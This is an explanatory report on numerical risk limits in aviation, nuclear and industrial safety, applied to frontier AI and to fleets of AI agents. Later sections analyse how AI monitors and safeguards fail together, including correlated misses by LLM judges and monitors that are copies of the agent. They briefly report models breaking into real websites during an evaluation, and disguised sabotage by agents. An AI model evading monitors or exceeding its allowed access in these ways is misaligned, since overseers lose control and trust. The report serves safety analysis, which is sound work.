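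The NRC uses these goals mainly to judge whether its rules as a whole are strict enough, not to license individual plants. NRC staff describe the policy as "not a regulation". In 1990, the Commission decided that risk estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements.

The goals also omit some harms. The 1983 draft excluded sabotage because there was no basis for measuring its risk, and no goal covers contaminated land. An accident that made a region uninhabitable without exposing anyone to a dangerous dose would not count against either health objective.

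### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets limits for individual protective functions, such as a trip that shuts down a boiler when the pressure gets too high. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | Dangerous failures per demand, if demands come at most once a year | Dangerous failures per hour, if demands are more frequent or continuous |
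|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

The columns roughly agree for a function that has to act once a year. If it fails on one demand in 10,000, it fails once in 10,000 years, or about 10⁻⁸ times per hour. They diverge when demands are frequent. A filter on AI agents' actions that received 10,000 dangerous commands a day and missed one in 10,000 would let through one a day on average. The hourly column applies to such a filter, and a ceiling of 10⁻⁸ per hour allows one miss in about 42 billion commands.

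The SIL 4 limit on failures is 10⁻⁴ per demand or 10⁻⁸ per hour. Rabanser and colleagues incorrectly give it as a probability of 10⁻⁵, without a unit.

An operator chooses a level by comparing the tolerable frequency of the dangerous event with its frequency without the safety function. Suppose a vessel would burst once in 10 years without a trip, and the tolerable frequency is once in 20,000 years. The trip may then fail on at most one demand in 2,000, which requires SIL 3. The standard does not set the tolerable frequency, so regulators or operators must set it.

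### Three bands and a curve

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), published its answer in 2001. The HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* divides risks into three bands:

| Band | Yearly risk of death for one person | What the operator has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 for workers or 1 in 10,000 for the public | Reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, barring exceptional reasons |
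| Tolerable if ALARP | Between the other two | Reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable" |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Usually nothing more, unless a further measure is reasonably practicable |

HSE calls these figures guidelines and concedes that the upper limits "rarely bite". In 1999–2000, construction workers' yearly risk of death was 1 in 21,438, far below the limit. What an operator must do therefore depends mostly on ALARP, which requires it to adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

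Suppose a guard rail costs £20,000 a year and cuts the yearly risk of death for each of 100 workers from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. The rail would save an average of 0.005 lives a year, worth £10,000 if a life is valued at £2 million. An ordinary cost–benefit test would reject the rail. Under ALARP the operator might still have to install it, because a cost of twice the benefit may not be grossly disproportionate.

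That rule may change. The UK government's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) criticized an overly conservative culture in nuclear regulation. The law firm Burges Salmon's *A proportionate approach to health & safety risk* reports that the review recommended replacing gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate. The prime minister accepted all the recommendations in principle and promised to implement them within two years, according to Burges Salmon's *Unlocking the future* (2025). HSE had said in June 2025 that it did not intend to change the principles of its three-band framework.

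HSE limits risk per person per year, so the permitted risk stays the same as use grows. If a machine runs twice as often, each run has to carry half the risk. Aviation's limit per flight hour, by contrast, permits more accidents as people fly more.

Individual risk alone does not distinguish one accident that kills 100 people from 100 accidents that kill one each. To distinguish them, regulators use frequency–fatality (FN) curves, which plot F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N or more people, against N. An FN curve used as a limit caps F at every N, which imposes a chance constraint at each one. In 1967, F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority suggested a similar criterion for reactors, using the amount of radioactive iodine released instead of the number of deaths.

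HSE fixes one point on the curve. It regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. The slope of the curve then determines the limit for other sizes:

| Deaths in one accident | F = 0.01/N | F = 0.5/N² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 per year | 1 in 200 per year |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 per year | 1 in 5,000 per year |
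| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 per year | 1 in 500,000 per year |

Both curves allow large accidents less often than small ones. Under the first, each tenfold range of N still adds the same expected number of deaths, about 0.02 a year. Only the second reflects a particular aversion to disasters, because it makes large accidents contribute fewer expected deaths than small ones. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed a milder aversion. It would have raised the number of early deaths to the power 1.2, so that 100 deaths in one accident would count as about 250. The 1986 goals do not include this weighting.

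### What each justification assumes

Aviation's limit is based on its past accident record. Deriving it required enough flight hours to measure the accident rate and sort accidents by cause. At one severe accident per million hours, ten million hours produce about ten accidents, of which perhaps one is caused by the aircraft's systems. The method also assumes that new aircraft will resemble old ones and that the risk passengers faced in the 1960s was acceptable. AI agents have no comparable record of failures per task.

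Dividing the total by 100 also assumes that engineers can list the catastrophic failure conditions in advance. The list contains effects, not causes, so an operator could draft one for an agent, with entries such as permanent loss of customers' data. Finding everything that might cause each effect would be much harder.

Regulators can set a limit relative to background risk, such as the NRC's 0.1%, without an accident history. But checking compliance requires a model of how accidents happen, and the NRC's advisory committee warned in 1987 that such analysis is inevitably incomplete. This kind of limit also works only if few sources threaten the same person. One reactor that adds 0.1% to a neighbor's risk of accidental death makes little difference, but 1,000 AI deployments that each added 0.1% would double that risk.

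Cost–benefit analysis requires a monetary value for the harm and an estimate of how much each measure reduces it, so it can only assess measures against failures that someone has already identified. It sets no upper limit on risk by itself, so HSE adds the unacceptable band. It accommodates change better than the other approaches because ALARP requires operators to reassess their safety measures as knowledge and technology develop.

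HSE's figure of 50 deaths is based on public consent. It comes from studies of the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames, which Parliament discussed. Ministers judged the risk there, after improvements, to be just tolerable. HSE cautions that the criterion may not suit other hazards, such as dam bursts or crowds in stadiums. The 2025 review also favors political over expert judgment, recommending that the government, rather than individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk.

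Consent of this kind takes time and requires an identifiable public. The people at risk from the industrial sites on Canvey Island lived nearby and had a government that could decide for them, whereas one AI agent can have users in many countries. The NRC needed two workshops, a draft for public comment and a two-year trial to settle goals for reactors that run for decades, but an AI developer may replace its model several times a year.

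### Development rigor in place of a measured failure rate

The FAA intends its figures for hazards that are "statistically controllable", such as parts that wear out at a known rate. Software doesn't wear out, but a design error typically produces the same failure whenever the triggering conditions occur, so the failure rate depends on how often those conditions occur. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible or impractical, so it lets manufacturers rely on development assurance, a disciplined process of writing requirements, building the system to meet them, and checking the result. The process is stricter when the possible failure is worse.

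The FAA recognizes DO-178C, the current version of an industry standard for aircraft software. It sets 26 objectives for software whose failure would be minor and 71 for software whose failure could be catastrophic. At the strictest level, engineers trace requirements to code and back, and test that each condition in a branching decision can change the outcome by itself.

IEC 61508 similarly applies its numerical limits to random hardware faults and recommends software development techniques according to the SIL. It highly recommends formal methods (mathematical specification and proof) at SIL 4, but only recommends them at SIL 2 and 3. Under either standard, developers normally don't have to measure how often the software fails.

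One reason is that testing couldn't confirm a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. In *Aircraft Software Certification*, Rushby calculates that this would take 114,000 years, and estimates that random testing can only verify rates down to about one failure in 10,000 demands.

A careful process can also support a different claim, that the software contains no dangerous fault at all. Let q be the probability that this is true, and suppose that faulty software would fail with probability p on each flight. Then:

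P(no failure in n flights) = q + (1 − q)(1 − p)ⁿ

The result never falls below q, however large n becomes. If q is 99%, a fleet has at least a 99% chance of completing its service life without such a failure, and nobody has to measure a tiny p. But q is an engineering judgment, with little data to check it against.

The main criticism of the whole approach is that it lacks evidence. Each SIL is ten times stricter than the one below, but IEC 61508 offers no data showing that the techniques for a higher level make software ten times more reliable. Prescribed processes can also leave the reasoning implicit. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* contrasts them with a safety case, in which the developer sets out explicit claims, the evidence for them and the argument that connects the two.

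Rigor also cannot correct a bad requirement. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from one sensor. The software worked as designed, but Boeing had assumed that pilots would counter it within seconds. Congress responded with a 2020 law instructing the FAA to have manufacturers clearly document failure modes and pilot response times, and the FAA's current circular carries out that instruction.

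The FAA defends its approach by pointing to a service record that it considers acceptable. That record also reflects fail-safe design, backup systems and trained crews, so it can't show how much careful programming contributes.

This method works poorly for trained models. Engineers can trace a line of ordinary code to a requirement, but nobody writes a language model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. The code that runs a model has few branches, and testing all of them would not show whether the model will delete a database. Developers can still apply the method to the conventional software around an agent, such as permission checks and backup systems.

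## Which limits have been proposed or adopted for AI

Aviation and nuclear regulators limit how often accidents may happen, but most limits on advanced AI concern what a model can do. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) calls these capability thresholds. One example is a rule that a model needs extra safeguards once it can guide a novice through making a biological weapon. The paper distinguishes capability thresholds from risk thresholds, which cap the likelihood of a given amount of harm. For example, a risk threshold might forbid releasing a model if that would raise the yearly probability of a biological attack by more than one in 10,000.

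Developers can test for a capability before release, but capability is only a proxy for risk. Harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can access it, and how well society defends itself. A model that 100 vetted laboratories use under supervision is less dangerous than an identical one that anybody can download, yet both fall on the same side of a capability threshold.

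Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better grounded than capability thresholds, because they concern harm itself, but much harder to apply. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about attackers and society's weak points. They therefore recommend that developers first choose a risk threshold and then build a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to harm. Developers can use the risk model to identify which capabilities would breach the threshold and which safeguards would prevent that.

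In a hypothetical case, 50 groups a year try to build a biological weapon, and without AI each has a one in 100,000 chance of success. The risk threshold allows AI to add one in 1,000 to the yearly probability that some group succeeds. If every group can use the model, it can raise each group's chance to three in 100,000 without exceeding the risk threshold, so the capability threshold is a tripling of an attacker's chances. If safeguards keep nine in ten groups from getting help, the model can multiply the remaining groups' chances by 21. With 500 groups and no safeguards, the capability threshold is an increase of only 20%, and hardly anyone knows the number of groups to within a factor of ten.

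Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, because risk estimates are so unreliable. A company whose estimate exceeds the limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run more tests.

AI companies have mostly not stated how much risk they would accept. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 of them promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, but the wording let them define those thresholds by capabilities instead of risk estimates. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the published frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. The scores don't measure how the companies behave in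 practice. Still, if a company doesn't state the level of risk it is aiming for, outsiders can't check whether its capability thresholds are set correctly.

### Proposed numbers

Koessler and colleagues found that regulators outside AI set acceptable probabilities in three ways. They look at the risks people accept in daily life, copy a limit from another industry, or weigh costs against benefits. Copying is the most common, but limits differ by industry and country. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

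People who fear that AI could cause human extinction often argue that the limit on that risk should be at least as strict as those for buildings, bridges and aircraft, whose failure would kill far fewer people. Designers of American highway bridges aim for a failure probability of about one in 4,000 over 75 years, or roughly one in 320,000 a year.

Extinction would kill everyone alive, so a yearly extinction probability of one in 1,000 exposes each person to at least that much risk of death. Any extinction risk above one in 10,000 a year would therefore exceed HSE's public limit for every person on Earth, even if everyone dying together were considered no worse than the same number of separate deaths.

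Going beyond that minimum is harder. If the two frequency–fatality curves through HSE's 50-death criterion are extended to eight billion deaths, the milder one gives a limit of about one in 800 billion a year, and the steeper one gives about one in 10²⁰. No evidence could show that an AI system meets either limit. The comparison with bridges shows how strict a limit should be, but not how to check that an AI system meets it. Engineers can calculate the loads on a bridge and test its steel, whereas nobody has a comparable theory of how a language model might cause extinction.

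In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a highly advanced system, citing a precedent from the Manhattan Project. According to a 1959 interview, Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped work on the bomb if the chance of destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, later rejected this account, writing that igniting the atmosphere was impossible, not merely improbable. AI companies would have to rely largely on judgment, without the kind of known equations that could settle the physicists' question.

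### Laws, codes and company frameworks in late 2026

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, a voluntary code of practice released by the European Commission in July 2025 gives them a way to comply. Under Commitment 4 of the code, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies specify their own criteria for acceptable risk and use them to decide whether to proceed. Under the code, these criteria should consist mainly of measurable capability tiers, to which a company may add risk estimates. The code does not set an acceptable probability itself. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

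California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The law doesn't specify how probable the harm must be to meet this definition. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that includes the thresholds they use to identify dangerous capabilities. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million per violation, but add that it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

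The definition leaves out much of what can go wrong with agents. It covers only incidents in which a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, evades control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If an agent accidentally deleted $2 billion worth of records, the incident would probably fall outside the definition, as would the same loss spread over thousands of separate incidents.

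New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature originally wrote it, would have banned the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion of damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that amendments would drop the ban and bring the law close to California's. The New York law takes effect in January 2027.

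Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) pairs capability thresholds with safeguards. The company will consider its threshold for automated AI research met if, for example, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if automation plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. Anthropic uses "catastrophic" for existential threats and the destabilization of global systems, and addresses California's much lower threshold for what counts as catastrophic in separate documents.

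Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. The company now distinguishes what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Zvi Mowshowitz objected in his commentary *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

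OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) also rely on capability levels. OpenAI defines severe harm numerically, but neither company gives a maximum acceptable probability for it.

| Source of the limit | Harm that counts | Form of the limit | Who judges whether the risk is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code | Systemic risks, including loss of control and large-scale attacks | Company's own criteria, mainly capability tiers | Company, with EU supervision |
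| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage | "Foreseeable and material risk", with the company's own capability thresholds | Company |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Close to California's | Close to California's | Company |
| Anthropic | Existential threats, destabilization of global systems | Capability thresholds, with verbal ratings of risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
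| OpenAI (2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Capability levels | Company leadership |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | "Severe harm", without a figure | Capability levels | Company |

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's periodic risk reports go beyond capability thresholds by rating the risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic (2026) has said the reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but they give the ratings in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, rates the risk of sabotage by the company's models as "very low but not negligible". It rates automated research as "very low" and help with novel chemical or biological weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

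*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of sabotage and related misbehavior "very low, but not fully negligible" for the models of summer 2025. In June 2026 Anthropic corrected the summary of a document on two new models, where the risk was listed as "low" instead of the main text's "very low". The company raised the rating to "low" in its August report (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

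Readers can't tell whether the change from "very low" to "low" means twice the risk or 100 times the risk. Some of the change may not reflect higher risk at all, because Anthropic attributes it to greater uncertainty after its models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests. The rating therefore combines a best estimate with a margin for doubt, which a numerical limit would keep separate. Verbal ratings also can't be added, so four risks that are each "very low" have no definite total.

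The August report does define the quantity that the word describes. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, it is the expected catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior that safeguards fail to prevent. For each type of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies three factors: the probability that it occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that safeguards miss. This has the form of a limit on expected loss, but it is stated in words rather than numbers. Mowshowitz accepts the equation but doubts that it is useful, because nobody knows how to measure the factors.

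Outsiders can still test the reasoning. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the February report's part on automated research, with access to some non-public material. It concluded that the report did not adequately support the rating of "very low" and found significant problems with the rigor of the argument. This criticism of the evidence does not imply that the risk was high.

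### Marginal risk and a moving baseline

Marginal risk is the amount that a decision adds to a baseline. Cyberattacks happen without AI, so a limit on AI has to separate the attacks AI causes from the rest. Koessler and colleagues advise stating the increase in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Anthropic's February report uses a relative figure to choose which kinds of sabotage to study first, starting with those that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by, for example, 50% or more. A 50% increase is five percentage points if the baseline likelihood is 10%, but only 0.05 percentage points if it is 0.1%.

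Supporters of marginal limits point out that a company controls only the risk it adds. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe. On this view, an absolute limit that binds only careful companies can increase total risk.

The trouble is that yesterday's additions become part of today's baseline. If the yearly probability of a catastrophe starts at R₀ and each release may raise it by a fraction r, then after n releases it can reach

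Rₙ = R₀(1 + r)ⁿ

If R₀ is 1% and r is 10%, each release adds little to the probability, but four companies that each release six models in a year can raise it to almost 10% without breaking the limit. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lower standards across the industry in this way.

Measuring marginal risk causes another problem when the risks from different models overlap. Two companies might release equally capable models in the same week, where either model alone would raise the yearly probability of an attack from 1% to 2% and the second would add nothing to the first. Each company could truthfully claim that its marginal risk is zero given the other's release, although together they would have doubled the risk. Koessler and colleagues add that if the baseline includes models that competitors are only expected to release, every company can behave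 recklessly because it expects the others to.

A fixed baseline stops the drift. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons compares a model's help with what people could do with only the best AI models of 2023, and OpenAI's threshold for help to novices uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Each company can still use up the full allowance, so capping the total also requires someone to divide that total among the companies.

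Anthropic has not ruled out marginal arguments but sets conditions for using them. If industry-wide risk is high and the company proceeds partly because competitors pose similar risks, its report must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe its efforts to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. These rules make increases in the baseline risk easier to notice but don't limit them.

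### Discipline or false precision

Koessler and colleagues argue that a company that sets a risk threshold in advance will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. They also argue that thresholds in a common unit, such as expected deaths, let a company spend its safety budget consistently across cyberattacks, weapons and other dangers. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit tolerance makes any later weakening of it visible.

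Critics reply that a number based on thin evidence looks more reliable than it is, and that a company with a limit to meet has a reason to estimate low. The second objection also applies to capability thresholds, which are set in words instead of numbers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had reached a threshold, because that would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way around it.

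There is also disagreement about how to produce the estimate. Risk modelers have tried breaking cyberattacks into steps and asking security experts how likely an attacker with a given AI model is to succeed at each one. Narrow questions are easier to answer, and they show where experts disagree. But multiplying fixed factors doesn't account for more attackers joining in when attacks are profitable or defenders responding when losses grow, so experts can agree on every step and still reject the total.

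Reactor safety offers some support for trying anyway. The first large study of accident probabilities at American reactors, in 1975, drew so much criticism that the NRC partly disowned it in early 1979. But the study's ranking of causes proved more useful than its estimate of the total risk. It had found that seemingly minor faults contributed more to the risk than the dramatic failures regulators had focused on, and the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979 began with such faults.

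The case for numerical limits on AI agents is strongest where the relevant events can be counted. Mowshowitz notes that in one Anthropic evaluation, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and broke into real websites in three incidents, which the company discovered only in a later review. That is about one incident per 47,000 occasions. Anyone can compare this rate with a limit, although it isn't a rate of catastrophe and the rate in ordinary use may differ.

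Any probability assigned to extinction is a judgment, because there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. A numerical range is still more informative than a verbal description such as "low, with substantial uncertainty". If a board learns that its experts' estimates run from one in a million to one in 100, it knows that they disagree by a factor of 10,000 and that the decision depends on whom it believes.

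### Benefits against catastrophe

Anthropic concludes in its February report that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", because continuing keeps the company in a position to do beneficial things. Its policy requires every such report to explain whether the benefits justify the risks. Koessler and colleagues agree that larger benefits can justify looser limits, and describe how maritime regulators worked out how much benefit to require for each expected death. The regulators took the ratio from aviation and measured benefit by company revenue. For AI, revenue would miss much of the value of scientific advances.

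Opponents answer that the people who would die in a catastrophe have not all agreed to take the risk, and that no later benefit can compensate them. They also argue that the risk should be compared with the loss from delay, since waiting a year for safer technology forgoes only one year of benefits.

Even a calculation that only adds up lives can produce a strict limit. If releasing a model a year early would save 100,000 lives through faster medical research, but might kill all eight billion people, the expected deaths equal the lives saved when the probability of catastrophe is one in 80,000. Counting future generations would make the limit stricter. If early release would instead save ten million lives, the break-even probability rises to one in 800, which is more than ten times HSE's upper limit for a member of the public.

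So the two sides disagree mainly when the claimed benefits are enormous. A fixed ceiling like HSE's seems safer for AI, because the benefits are about as hard to estimate as the risks. Without a ceiling, a company that supplies both estimates could justify almost any decision.

### Who may accept a risk for the public

Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* compares AI with nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. In those four industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and companies have to show that they meet it, whereas AI companies largely do both. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to deploy. The board and the trust learn of the decision afterwards, except when the argument relies heavily on marginal risk.

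Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate body to set the limit, because it involves value judgments about whose lives to put at risk and for what. Anthropic largely shares this goal and recommends in its policy that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether that case is adequate, ideally under shared international standards.

The practical objection to government limits is that regulators know less about the models than the companies do. Frequent releases and users in many countries also make public consent hard to obtain. Countries disagree even about more local hazards. According to Behrens and Özcan, France's limit on the frequency of reactor failure is ten times stricter than America's. Until governments act, companies will keep accepting risks on the public's behalf, whether or not they disclose how large those risks are.

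These objections apply more to estimating the probability of a catastrophe than to setting a limit on it. A government doesn't need to understand a model's inner workings to decide what probability of 50 deaths, or of a billion dollars in damage, its citizens should have to bear. California has already set those two levels of harm. The developer, which knows the model best, could then estimate the probability. But it also has the strongest reason to estimate low, so Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators may need to make their own estimates.

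## Dividing a yearly limit among tasks and safeguards

Dividing a yearly limit by the number of tasks gives a limit per task. A developer then has to decide how much of the protection will come from the agent and how much from its safeguards.

The example below does both for a fleet, meaning all the copies of an agent that one company runs. Its inputs, including the yearly limit, are assumptions chosen to give round numbers.

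| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly limit for the fleet | 1 catastrophe in 10,000 years | Assumption |
| Tasks per year | 1 billion | Assumption |
| Share of tasks that give access to anything catastrophic | 1 in 10,000 | Assumption |
| High-stakes tasks per year | 100,000 | 10⁹ × 10⁻⁴ |
| Allowed catastrophes per high-stakes task | 1 in a billion | 10⁻⁴ / 10⁵ |
| Dangerous actions that the safeguards miss | 1 in 1,000 | Assumption |
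| Allowed agent failures per high-stakes task | 1 in a million | 10⁻⁹ / 10⁻³ |

A high-stakes task is one that gives the agent access to something it could use to cause catastrophic harm, such as a production database. The agent fails when it attempts a catastrophic action, whether or not a safeguard stops it. An agent that used its full allowance would make about one such attempt every ten years across the whole fleet.

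The calculation assumes that the other 99.99% of tasks are harmless, and a small error in that assumption can add more risk than everything else in the calculation. Suppose one in a million of those tasks gives the agent dangerous access that nobody noticed, and the safeguards cover only tasks that the operator has marked as high-stakes. The fleet then performs about 1,000 unguarded high-stakes tasks a year. If the agent fails on one in a million of them, these tasks add an average of one catastrophe per 1,000 years, which is ten times the entire limit.

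### Fault trees and layers of protection

Engineers keep track of such allocations with fault trees. The accident goes at the top, with its immediate causes below it and their causes below those. An OR gate joins causes when any one of them is enough, and their probabilities roughly add if they are small. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and their probabilities multiply if the causes are independent. In the example, a catastrophe sits above an AND gate with two inputs: the agent attempts a catastrophic action, and the safeguards miss it.

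Different kinds of catastrophe belong under an OR gate, since any one of them is enough to count as a catastrophe, so they have to share the yearly limit. If the limit is one catastrophe in 10,000 years and four kinds get equal shares, each kind may happen at most once in 40,000 years on average. A company could also give a larger share to the harm that is hardest to prevent, and reserve some of the limit for causes that nobody has listed.

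NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) advises analysts to generally leave out human "errors of commission", in which someone takes a wrong action instead of omitting a right one. The possible wrong actions are too many to list, and their probabilities are too hard to assess. An agent's catastrophic action is an error of this kind. A fault tree can include it as a single event but cannot supply its probability.

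Chemical engineers use a simpler method called layer of protection analysis, which has spread since a 2001 book on it, according to AIChE's *Overview of Conditional Modifiers*. They take the yearly frequency of an event that could start an accident, multiply it by the failure probability of each layer of protection, and compare the result with a target. For the fleet:

100,000 high-stakes tasks × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁴ catastrophes per year

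The analyst gives each initiating cause its own row and adds up the rows. An agent might need one row for honest mistakes, another for instructions planted by attackers and a third for deliberate sabotage. A reviewer who catches 999 of every 1,000 careless deletions may catch a much smaller share of those a model has tried to disguise.

The method's rules require the layers to be independent, as training slides from Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) explain. Without independence, the correct formula is

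P(catastrophe) = P(agent fails) × P(safeguards miss | agent fails)

The last term is the probability that the safeguards miss a dangerous action, given that this agent has attempted it. Testing the safeguards on a collection of typical dangerous actions estimates this probability only if the agent's own failures resemble that collection.

### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause defeats several safeguards, or many copies of a system, at once. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of three backup components that each fail once in 1,000 times. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion times. If 1% of failures (a share engineers call the beta factor) come from a shared cause, such as a manufacturing flaw, all three fail together about once in 100,000 times, which is 10,000 times as often.

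Now suppose that 1% of the agent's failures also defeat its safeguards. The safeguards still miss one in 1,000 of the rest, so the share that gets through is

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011

About 1.1% of dangerous actions get through instead of 0.1%. To stay within one catastrophe per billion high-stakes tasks, the agent may now fail on only about nine in every 100 million of them.

| Failures that also defeat the safeguards | Other failures that the safeguards miss | Share that gets through | Agent's allowance per high-stakes task |
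|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 100 in 100 million |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1% | 9 in 100 million |
| 1% | 1 in a million | 1.0% | 10 in 100 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 0.2% | 50 in 100 million |

Making the safeguards 1,000 times better at catching the other failures barely changes the allowance, but cutting the common cause to a tenth raises it more than fivefold. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), on the underground experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, recommends protecting against common causes with barriers that use different measurements, technologies or power sources. For an agent, these barriers could be a language model that reviews each command, a database server that blocks bulk deletions regardless of the review's outcome, and backups under a separate account.

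Whether failures are independent also matters for training methods. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives an example in which the probability that several safety techniques all fail is one in ten billion, but this figure holds only if their failures are independent.

### Why models fail together

Many monitors are language models, and some are copies of the agent they monitor. Copies have the same weights, so if the agent mistakes a live server for a test server, its copy is likely to make the same mistake. Models from different companies can also share mistakes because they learn from much of the same text. A monitor also often reads the same files as the agent, so an outdated document or a planted instruction can mislead both.

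Shared weights also make failures cluster in time. The agent described earlier has one chance in 1,000 of a hidden flaw that makes it fail once in every 1,000 tasks. If each year's release carries that risk on high-stakes tasks, the fleet meets its allowance of one in a million on average. But a flawed release would make about 100 attempts in its year, and even with independent safeguards there would be almost a 10% chance that at least one got through, which is nearly 1,000 times the yearly limit.

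Developing systems separately doesn't guarantee that they fail independently. In the 1980s, Knight and Leveson had programmers separately write versions of the same program, and found that the versions failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by five coding agents, using 23 models, and again found substantial common-mode failure.

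*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had guessed at random. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Models that graded other models tended to overrate less accurate ones, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given the same answer.

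These figures describe which mistake two models make when both are wrong, but allocating the limit requires knowing how often a second safeguard misses what the first has missed. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured this on 560 proposed agent actions that a safeguard should block. The safeguards were a set of 174 text-matching rules and four language models acting as judges.

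| Safeguards | Missed separately | Missed by both, if independent | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

When one of the two judges missed an action, the other missed it about half the time. Using judges from different companies helped little. The rules and the judge seemed to miss actions almost independently, although Yang had too few cases to establish this. All five safeguards together missed two of the 560 actions, or one in 280. Multiplying their separate miss rates, as if the safeguards were independent, gives about one in 280,000. Two misses are too few for a precise estimate, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is more than 100 times the multiplied rate.

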